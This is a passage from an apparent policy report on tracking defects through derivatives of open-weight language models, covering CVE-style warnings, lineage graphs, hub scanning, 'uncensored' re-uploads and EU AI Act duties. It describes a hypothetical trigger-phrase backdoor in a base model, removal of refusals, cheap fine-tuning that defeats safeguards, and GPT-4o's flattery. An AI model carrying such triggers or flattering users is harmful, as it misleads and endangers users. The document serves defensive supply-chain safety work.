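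A hub that displays the four states should show each state next to its claim and never combine several claims into one badge. Otherwise, B could appear as "tested" because of its refusal rate, although nobody has ruled out a hidden trigger. For results carried over from a relative, the page should also name the relative and give the number of prompts in the check and the upper limit. A reader could then see that Q's label rests on a full test of M and a check of 300 prompts on Q itself.

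## Warning about defects and withdrawing models

A model's page can show good test results for months before someone finds a defect that none of the tests covered. If the defect is in B, the people who run F1, F2, M and Q also need to know. The software industry has a working system for passing on such warnings, and parts of it would work for models. But each derivative is a separate copy that someone has to test and remake, and nobody can recall the files people have already downloaded.

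### How software warnings work

When someone finds a security flaw in a program, an authorised organisation, often the program's supplier, gives it a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier such as CVE-2022-27651 so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require the flaw's record to list at least one product as affected or possibly affected.

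A database then lists the affected versions. The flaw above is in Buildah, a tool for packaging software. Its entry, shown in OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source*, lists the flaw as introduced in version 0 and fixed in version 1.25.0. Because version numbers have an order, a program can work out that version 1.24 has the flaw and 1.26 does not.

OSV's scanner checks a product against the database by reading either a bill of materials or a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package in a project, including packages that other packages need. Since a product may never run the flawed code it contains, the supplier can issue a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement that the product is affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) reports that the program began a pilot in April 2026 to make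 its records more useful on this point.

The Log4j flaw shows why scanners have to follow indirect dependencies. Log4j is a Java library for writing logs, and a flaw that let attackers run their own code through it became public in December 2021. Google (2021) found that 35,863 packages in the main Java repository depended on the affected code, but only about 7,000 did so directly. In some packages, the flaw was nine levels down. Developers often had to wait for the packages they depended on to be fixed first. After almost a week, about 13% of the affected packages had a fixed version.

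### Following a defect from B to Q

Suppose a researcher finds that B recommends dangerous drug doses whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase. The researcher's report includes B's tensor digest and a test of 100 medical questions, each asked with and without the phrase.

A program can then follow the lineage graph forward from B and list F1, F2, M and Q. Descent alone doesn't show that these models still have the defect, so the program should mark all four as "unknown", a status CVE records already allow. Someone then runs the test on each model. The results below are invented.

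| Model | Dangerous answers with the phrase | Dangerous answers without it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Affected |
| F1 | 88 | 1 | Affected |
| F2 | 1 | 1 | No sign of the defect |
| M | 41 | 0 | Affected |
| Q | 36 | 1 | Affected |

The search must continue past F2, even though F2 passed. Fine-tuning may have weakened the defect without removing it, and merging F2 with another descendant of B could bring it back, just as merging a fine-tuned model with its original can restore refusals lost in fine-tuning.

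This process lacks several things that software has, including version ranges. Model derivatives have no natural order, so no rule like "everything before 1.25.0" can describe the affected ones. *Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2026) requires a database entry to list every affected version individually when versions don't fit into ranges. For a defect in the Qwen family, the entry could have to list more than 150,000 digests. The format also has no category for Hugging Face models, but its "upstream" field could link a warning about Q to the warning about M, and that one to the warnings about F1 and B.

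There is also no agreed test of whether a descendant is affected. For M, the answer depends on the prompts and the cutoff chosen. If a model that gives 41 dangerous answers counts as affected, it isn't obvious whether one that gives five does too. A defect report should therefore include the test and the cutoff, so that everyone checks descendants the same way.

The third gap is in how repairs reach derivative models. If B's developer releases a repaired version, B₂, the models descended from B don't change until their makers redo the steps that produced them. Each maker has to wait for the model theirs was built from to be updated, as with software that depended on Log4j through other packages.

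Simple arithmetic might offer a shortcut. If the laboratory made B₂ by training B a little further, F1's developer could add the repair directly to F1:

F1′ = F1 + (B₂ − B).

M's uploader could do the same without waiting for F1 and F2, because

M + (B₂ − B) = B₂ + ½(F1 − B) + ½(F2 − B),

which is exactly the average of the two repaired fine-tunes. But the repair may not work on weights that fine-tuning has since changed. Like any other safety patch, it produces a new derivative that needs its own tests.

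Adapters come closest to automatic updates. If an adapter's settings name B's repository without fixing a revision, users get B₂ as soon as B's owner uploads it there. This may also cause new problems, because the adapter was trained to work with B. Google describes the same trade-off in software. Java packages are usually set to use an exact version of each dependency, so each maintainer has to update that version to get a fix. Many JavaScript packages are set to allow a range of versions, so the next build can bring in both fixes and new faults.

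### Whether a defect in weights can get a CVE

The current CVE rules, in force since August 2026, don't exclude AI models. An organisation can't assign or refuse an identifier solely because a product uses machine learning. But some rules are hard to apply to weights. Products that share the same vulnerable code get one identifier, while products that may not share it should get separate ones. Every weight in F1 may differ slightly from its counterpart in B, so it is unclear whether the two models "share" the defect. A fault in a popular base model could need one identifier or thousands, depending on the answer.

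The rules generally exclude ways around a safeguard that everyone knows is imperfect, which probably covers most jailbreaks. They allow identifiers for products that someone has modified to be malicious, for example by adding a backdoor, so B's trigger phrase might qualify if somebody planted it. The case is weaker if the phrase arose by accident, because the rules define a vulnerability in terms of security, and bad medical advice may not count as a security problem.

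NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE identifiers should nearly always go to the software around a model. Any model that people can query freely is open to jailbreaks and attempts to extract its training data, so a separate CVE for each model would give users no new information. If a model file runs malicious code when someone loads it, the fault lies with the file format or the loading software. The one exception NVIDIA considers is deliberate poisoning of the training data that leaves a reproducible backdoor in particular weights.

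This is convincing for weaknesses that all models share, but the exception is too narrow. One of NVIDIA's criteria is whether an identifier would help users find and fix a problem specific to one model. An accidental trigger in B meets that criterion just as a planted one does, because people running F1 or Q need to know about either.

These defects also still lack standard terms. MITRE notes in its catalogue of software weaknesses that common attacks on AI remain difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI in July that drew more than 700 registrations, but it was about AI tools that find bugs in ordinary software.

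### AI flaw reports

Other reporting systems cover more kinds of AI defect but don't yet trace those defects to derivative models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they collected different information and rarely passed reports on in a form other systems could process. Most recorded only the model's name or left further details to a free-text field. A researcher whose finding affected several developers often had to fill in a separate form for each.

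FLARE-AI is their replacement for this repeated work. Its definition of a flaw, based partly on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, includes safety problems as well as security ones. The reporter fills in as few as six required fields, and the tool produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can send to several developers, databases and security agencies at once. If the report names a model, the tool adds that model's developer to the recipients.

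A FLARE-AI report on B's trigger would therefore reach B's developer but not necessarily the developers of F1 or Q. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through fine-tuning. Hugging Face helped develop the tool and hosts the lineage data, so it would be well placed to add a step that notifies the developers of derivative models. The report would also need a field for the tensor digest.

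### What hubs scan for

Hugging Face already scans uploaded files, partly with tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. The scans check mainly for dangerous code. Some older model formats can contain instructions that run as soon as someone loads the file, while the newer safetensors format stores only numbers and basic descriptions of them. Scanners can also detect suspicious operations built into a model's structure. They would not find B's trigger phrase, because B learned it in training and the file contains no suspicious code.

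Warnings about a model are not passed on to its derivatives, even when they concern dangerous code. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026, and found 3,757 of them referenced in the public code of 5,040 GitHub projects. None of the recurring usage patterns they extracted from a sample of this code included a check of where the model came from.

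They also found 419 declared fine-tunes of the flagged models, of which the database had flagged only 43. The other 376 are not necessarily safe. For example, one flagged sentiment classifier had 24 fine-tunes, most of which the scanners had not checked, and only four had moved to safetensors. Moving to safetensors removes code hidden in the old file format, but it would not fix a defect like B's, because the weights stay the same.

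### Models with their refusals removed

Warnings work only if users want to avoid the defect, but some people deliberately remove a model's refusals and advertise the result as "uncensored". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face, uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed re-uploads. If Hugging Face deleted only the originals, 70% of these repositories would remain.

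Three accounts made 52% of the re-uploads, and one of them made 36%. Acting against these accounts would remove far more copies than acting against the same number of original uploaders, 61% of whom had published only one uncensored model. But deleting an account can also remove many ordinary models. One of the three accounts has more than 26,000 models, and only a small share of them are uncensored.

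One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 re-uploads. 10a Labs reports that copies remain elsewhere but doesn't say how many. Ollama runs its own registry. Of 1,643 GitHub applications that the researchers linked to uncensored models, 43% mentioned Ollama in their documentation and only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. Removing a model from one site would not affect applications that get it from the other.

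These counts are approximate. The researchers searched mainly by keyword, so they could have missed models with unremarkable names. They then had GPT-5 sort the results in a single pass, without checking its accuracy against human judgements. It rejected 30.3% of the candidates as irrelevant, and nobody knows how many of the rest it misclassified. The researchers also counted repositories rather than distinct models, so several compressed versions of one model may each be counted. Re-uploads probably do outnumber originals despite these problems, but the exact ratio may be wrong.

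### Whether lineage graphs would make withdrawal work

A supply-chain graph like the one Rahman and colleagues built would work well for warning about openly labelled copies. Hugging Face could notify the owners of F1, F2, M and Q, put a warning on each model's page and point users to B₂. It could also block downloads of every confirmed copy if the defect were serious enough.

The graph would miss descendants with no declared parent, though comparing weights could find many of these. Even uploaders of uncensored models usually make the origin clear, perhaps because a well-known name attracts users. 10a Labs identified the original model's maker for all but 6.3% of the repositories. But if the hub started using this information to remove models, uploaders would have a reason to leave it out, which could make the graph less complete for warnings.

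Better records don't let developers recall a model that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues point out that when GPT-4o turned out to be excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI returned its users to an earlier version. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that developers of open-weight models can't ensure that users install an update.

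The software that runs a model can warn some users who have already downloaded a defective copy. OSV already accepts queries for known vulnerabilities in a particular commit of a program's code. A program such as Ollama could similarly look up a model's tensor digest before loading it and warn the user if the file has a known defect. This would work even if the user had renamed the file or deleted its model card. It would not work offline or if the version's digest were missing from the database, and users could ignore the warning.

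Deleting B can also make its descendants harder to check, because testers need B for comparison. The hub should therefore give approved testers access to a copy, keep B's digest public and leave a notice at the old address. The notice would also stop a stranger from taking over B's name, the way Saraf and Balassiano took over the names of abandoned accounts.

### False alarms

Log4j also shows that a warning can easily cover too many packages. Google's first count included packages that used either of two Log4j components, since the CVE record listed both. After a correction limited the flaw to one component, the number of affected packages fell by more than half, to about 17,000. Poor labels cause similar mistakes. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said at the CVE Program's July forum that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to match flaws to products and lead to false positives.

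The problem could be worse for models, because a defect may disappear during fine-tuning. Suppose B has 1,000 descendants and 300 still have the defect. Calling all 1,000 defective would be wrong for 700 of them. If a test catches 95% of affected models and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it produces 285 correct warnings and 35 false ones, but misses 15 affected models. The owners of untested descendants should therefore be asked to run the test rather than told that their model is defective.

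Testing for a known defect is cheap. At the earlier estimate of $0.51 per 300-prompt test, checking all 151,448 Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face counted in August would cost about $77,000 in computing, if they were all text models of typical size. Checking the most popular 1.5% would cost about $1,200.

Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so people need a way to challenge them. CVE records can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation, and OSV entries have a field for the date the entry was withdrawn. A hub would need both, and would have to send any correction to everyone who received the warning.

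### What a warning tells attackers

An attacker can use a public list of affected descendants to choose which models to target, and may be able to learn the trigger phrase from the test itself. In software, researchers often keep a flaw secret until the supplier has a fix ready. Secrecy works less well when thousands of people have to remake their own models. If each of 1,000 owners has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

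Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaw reports in one place creates a target for attackers. FLARE-AI therefore doesn't store the reports centrally, and reporters choose who receives them. But a lineage-based warning system has to keep a list of affected files somewhere.

The right amount of secrecy depends on how the defect causes harm. If B gives dangerous doses when asked ordinary questions, secrecy protects nobody and the warning should go out at once. If the harm requires a phrase that only an attacker would use, the hub could announce that B has a serious defect and keep the phrase private for a fixed period. The hub would run the test itself, starting with the most-downloaded descendants, and privately tell their owners the results. When the period ends, many descendants will still be unrepaired, but their users will have had time to switch to another model.

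## Who has reason or duty to keep the records

A hub can warn the owners of F1 and Q about a defect in B only if someone has recorded that both models descend from B. The people who could most easily record this usually gain little from doing so, and the people who would use the record can seldom reconstruct it. As of late 2026, the law does little to change this for ordinary derivatives.

### What each party knows and gains

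| Party | What it knows | Cost of recording it | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer (B's laboratory) | Training data, safety tests and the exact files it released | Small compared with training, but may expose trade secrets | Less blame for other people's changes |
| Modifier (makers of F1, F2 and M) | Parent, new data, settings and merge factors | Minutes if the software logs them, much more if someone has to reconstruct them | Can repeat its own work when B needs a repair |
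| Converter (Q's uploader) | Source file, settings and software version | Almost nothing if the software writes the record | Some trust from users |
| Hub | Upload dates, downloads, declared parents and the weights themselves | About $13,000 of computing to fingerprint every text model, plus downloads and staff | Better search and faster warnings |
| Deployer (for example, a hospital running Q) | Template, filters, tools and how people really use the model | Staff time to request and store records | Knows what to test and which warnings apply |

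Conversion programs could keep records most easily. They already read the parent's file and their own settings, so they could write the parent's digest and those settings into every file they make. Yet Liu and Tsai found that few popular GGUF repositories give even the version of the quantization software. Uploaders have no obvious reason to hide the version number, so it is probably missing because nothing records it for them.

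Records of fine-tuning are harder to make afterwards. Ngo, a Microsoft employee, says that people who can't see the original training process can, as a fallback, compile a bill of materials from the model card, code and configuration files. For Q, this would recover the architecture and probably the format, but not F1's training data unless F1's developer had described it somewhere. Ngo also suggests redacting confidential parts and using encryption and signed attestations, which might suit the company that made F1.

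The deployer has the most to gain from the records, but only a paying customer has much leverage. Someone who downloads Q for free can choose a different model but can't make Q's uploader answer questions.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Someone who significantly changes the generality, capabilities or systemic risk of another provider's model can become the provider of a new one.

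The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set a threshold for when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data.

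Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations. For an ordinary language model with N weights trained on D tokens, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6ND.

Suppose B has 27 billion weights and its laboratory trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is about 8.1 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all of B's weights on 100 million tokens would take F1's developer about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/50,000 of the threshold. Because both models have the same number of weights, only the number of training tokens matters, and F1's developer would have to train on more than 5 trillion to become a provider.

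Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, they can then use a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ otherwise. F1's compute would still be about 1/2,000 of the lower threshold. M and Q are further below it, because merging and quantization involve little or no training.

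Some derivatives do use this much compute. The 7-billion-weight version of Llemma, the mathematics model mentioned earlier, started from Llama 2 and had further training on slightly more than a third as many tokens as Llama 2 itself. But this training took place in two stages, the first of which produced CodeLlama, and neither stage alone reached a third. If regulators assess each modification separately, the last model in a long chain of derivatives could differ greatly from the original without anyone who modified it becoming a provider.

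Changes far below the threshold can still matter for safety. O'Brien and colleagues defeated post-training safeguards using less than 0.1% of the number of tokens in the original training, and merging can add another model's abilities without any training. A compute threshold is easy to apply and spares hobbyists, but it is a poor measure of whether a parent model's safety results still hold.

The threshold isn't absolute, because the guidelines aren't legally binding and the European Commission says each case needs its own assessment. In principle, regulators could treat a small but dangerous modification as significant, although the FAQ describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider.

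Responsibility for a derivative below the threshold is less clear. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, infers that the original provider remains responsible. It notes a likely exception when the modifier markets the model under its own name or trademark. Read broadly, that exception could cover most of the hub, because people normally upload derivatives under their own account names. This would conflict with the Commission's stated aim of sparing most modifiers, so a narrower reading seems more likely.

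### Exemptions and amendments

Releasing a model openly also removes some of the original provider's duties. EU law exempts providers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation for authorities, supplying it to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. To qualify, the provider must license the model so that anyone can use, modify and distribute it, must not monetize it, and must publish its weights, architecture and usage information. Models that pose systemic risk don't qualify. The law presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

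B was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. If it meets the other conditions, its laboratory must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The makers of F1, F2, M and Q have no duties as model providers if the compute threshold alone decides who counts as one. The only public record the Act would then require for the whole family is B's training-data summary, which would describe none of the steps from B to Q. For parent models released before August 2025, even that summary may not appear until August 2027, the deadline for their providers to comply.

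An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) does not list the rule on modifiers among the law's changes, and it still describes the open-source exemption as applying. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

The Commission has had full enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. These include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office expects to keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

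Companies that build products on derivative models may have a stronger duty. The Act requires detailed technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, including where their training data came from and how the developer tested them. A company that built Q into a tool for ranking job applicants would need information that only the makers of M, F1 and F2 have. But the Omnibus postponed these rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

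### Other laws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software bills of materials, as Ngo notes. From December 2027, this duty applies to manufacturers that commercially supply products with digital elements. It probably won't cover a hobbyist's free upload, and it is unclear whether a weight file alone counts as a product. The duty much more clearly applies to a company selling a program that contains Q. However, the list need only cover top-level dependencies, so the company might list Q without listing M, F1, F2 or B.

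California's frontier-model law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 40 times as many as B. Later fine-tuning counts towards that total, so the law might cover a large company that modifies a frontier-scale open model. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have similar laws, also aimed at large developers, that take effect in January 2027. These laws have little effect on the hobbyists and small firms that make most derivatives.

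### Official guidance and the demand for records

Governments have recommended AI bills of materials without requiring them. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, traces the guidance so far. In 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that software bills of materials should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a shared vision in 2025 and a list of 48 "minimum elements" in 2026.

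The G7 document states that its minimum elements are not mandatory, so Friedman and Leiserson argue that it can't serve as a baseline. They also consider some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. Their shorter starting list includes a model's name, version, digest, licence, supplier, original developer and lineage. They call lineage critical for tracing newly discovered risks, but hard to document precisely after a model has been merged or extensively retrained.

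The lack of adoption of bills of materials can be analysed as a problem of supply and demand. On the supply side, toolmakers need agreement about which fields to produce, but discussions could drag on as an academic exercise if no customers are waiting for the result. On the demand side, buyers could start requiring bills of materials, but each might ask for something different, and suppliers would have to meet many incompatible requests.

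Friedman and Leiserson therefore recommend that buyers first require suppliers to keep an internal inventory of the models, datasets and software in their products, good enough to assess new defects quickly. The payment card industry already requires a similar inventory for software. While suppliers build these inventories, a working group of companies, researchers and officials would agree on the minimum fields. Their draft legislation allows 540 days for this and another 180 to write the result into government purchasing rules, so the process would take about two years even if it started promptly.

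Purchasing rules would not bind the hobbyist who made F2, who has no customers, but they could affect which derivatives companies choose. Under the proposal, a supplier would have to record explicitly that unknown people had modified a model in unknown ways, which would make a well-documented alternative to Q easier to sell. The first stage is weak because customers would have to trust suppliers' statements about inventories the customers can't see. Friedman and Leiserson suggest contract law and outside certification as partial remedies.

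### What large developers documented

Original developers have the staff to keep good records, but few reported much about safeguards for open weights in late 2025. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten language model families. They chose the most-downloaded 2025 release from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads as of 15 October.

| Safeguard | Families whose documentation mentioned it |
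|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tampering evaluations | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Provenance techniques | 0 |

The researchers point out that a lack of documentation doesn't prove a developer did nothing. Their provenance category also covered specific techniques (watermarks, methods for inferring a model's ancestry and proofs of training), so it doesn't show how many developers sign files or name a parent model. IBM, for example, signs its Granite models, although Granite is one of the ten families whose documentation doesn't mention provenance techniques.

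At least two companies have gone further with newer releases, though not on provenance. Thinking Machines reported tampering tests for its Inkling models in July 2026. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 had no mention in any of the five categories, but the company released GLM-5.3 in stages the following August. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access and finally released the full weights.

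### Making records a condition of hosting

A hub could refuse to host any model that lacks a lineage record. It is well placed to do this because nearly every derivative that spreads widely passes through a few sites. Tse and colleagues describe distribution platforms and deployers as the main points of control once a developer has released the weights.

The most obvious objection is the burden on volunteers. If a record took five minutes to fill in by hand, the 2,400 or so models added to Hugging Face each day would require about 200 hours of work, mostly for files that almost nobody will download. Many people would probably enter anything that let them finish the form. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier, partly to avoid adding friction to the wider open ecosystem.

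A second objection is that lineage records could expose people who have good reasons not to attach their names to a model, such as a disapproving employer or government. But a record doesn't need a legal name, since uploaders can use a pseudonym when they state which file they started from and what they did to it. Identity checks would be a much larger demand, and the hub should justify them separately. Even a signature can reveal more than the uploader expects if the signing service publishes the account behind it in a permanent log.

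Strict rules could also drive uploaders to other sites, such as Ollama's registry. If they left, the hub would lose the information they now give voluntarily, and warnings would reach fewer people. The number who would leave is unknown and would depend on how much work the rules involved.

Automatic recording addresses much of the first objection and some of the third. Training, merging and conversion programs could write a short record by default, with the parent's digest and the settings, and let users remove anything private. The hub would then need to ask users only for what the software couldn't record. This would not stop a determined liar, but most records are probably missing because people never thought to keep them.

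A hub could also limit any requirement to popular models. The 1.5% of repositories that receive almost all downloads would account for about 36 of each day's uploads, which would cut the daily work from 200 hours to three. Like retesting, a popularity rule does little against deliberate misuse. It also applies late, because nobody knows on the first day which uploads will become popular. By the time a model becomes popular, its maker may have lost the settings.

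The two measures therefore work best together. Software would save the record when someone makes the model, and the hub would require it only after downloads pass a certain number. If the maker couldn't supply a missing entry, the hub could mark it "unknown" and keep hosting the file. An honest uploader would then have no reason to invent an answer or move to another site. A hospital considering Q could also see which steps nobody had documented.
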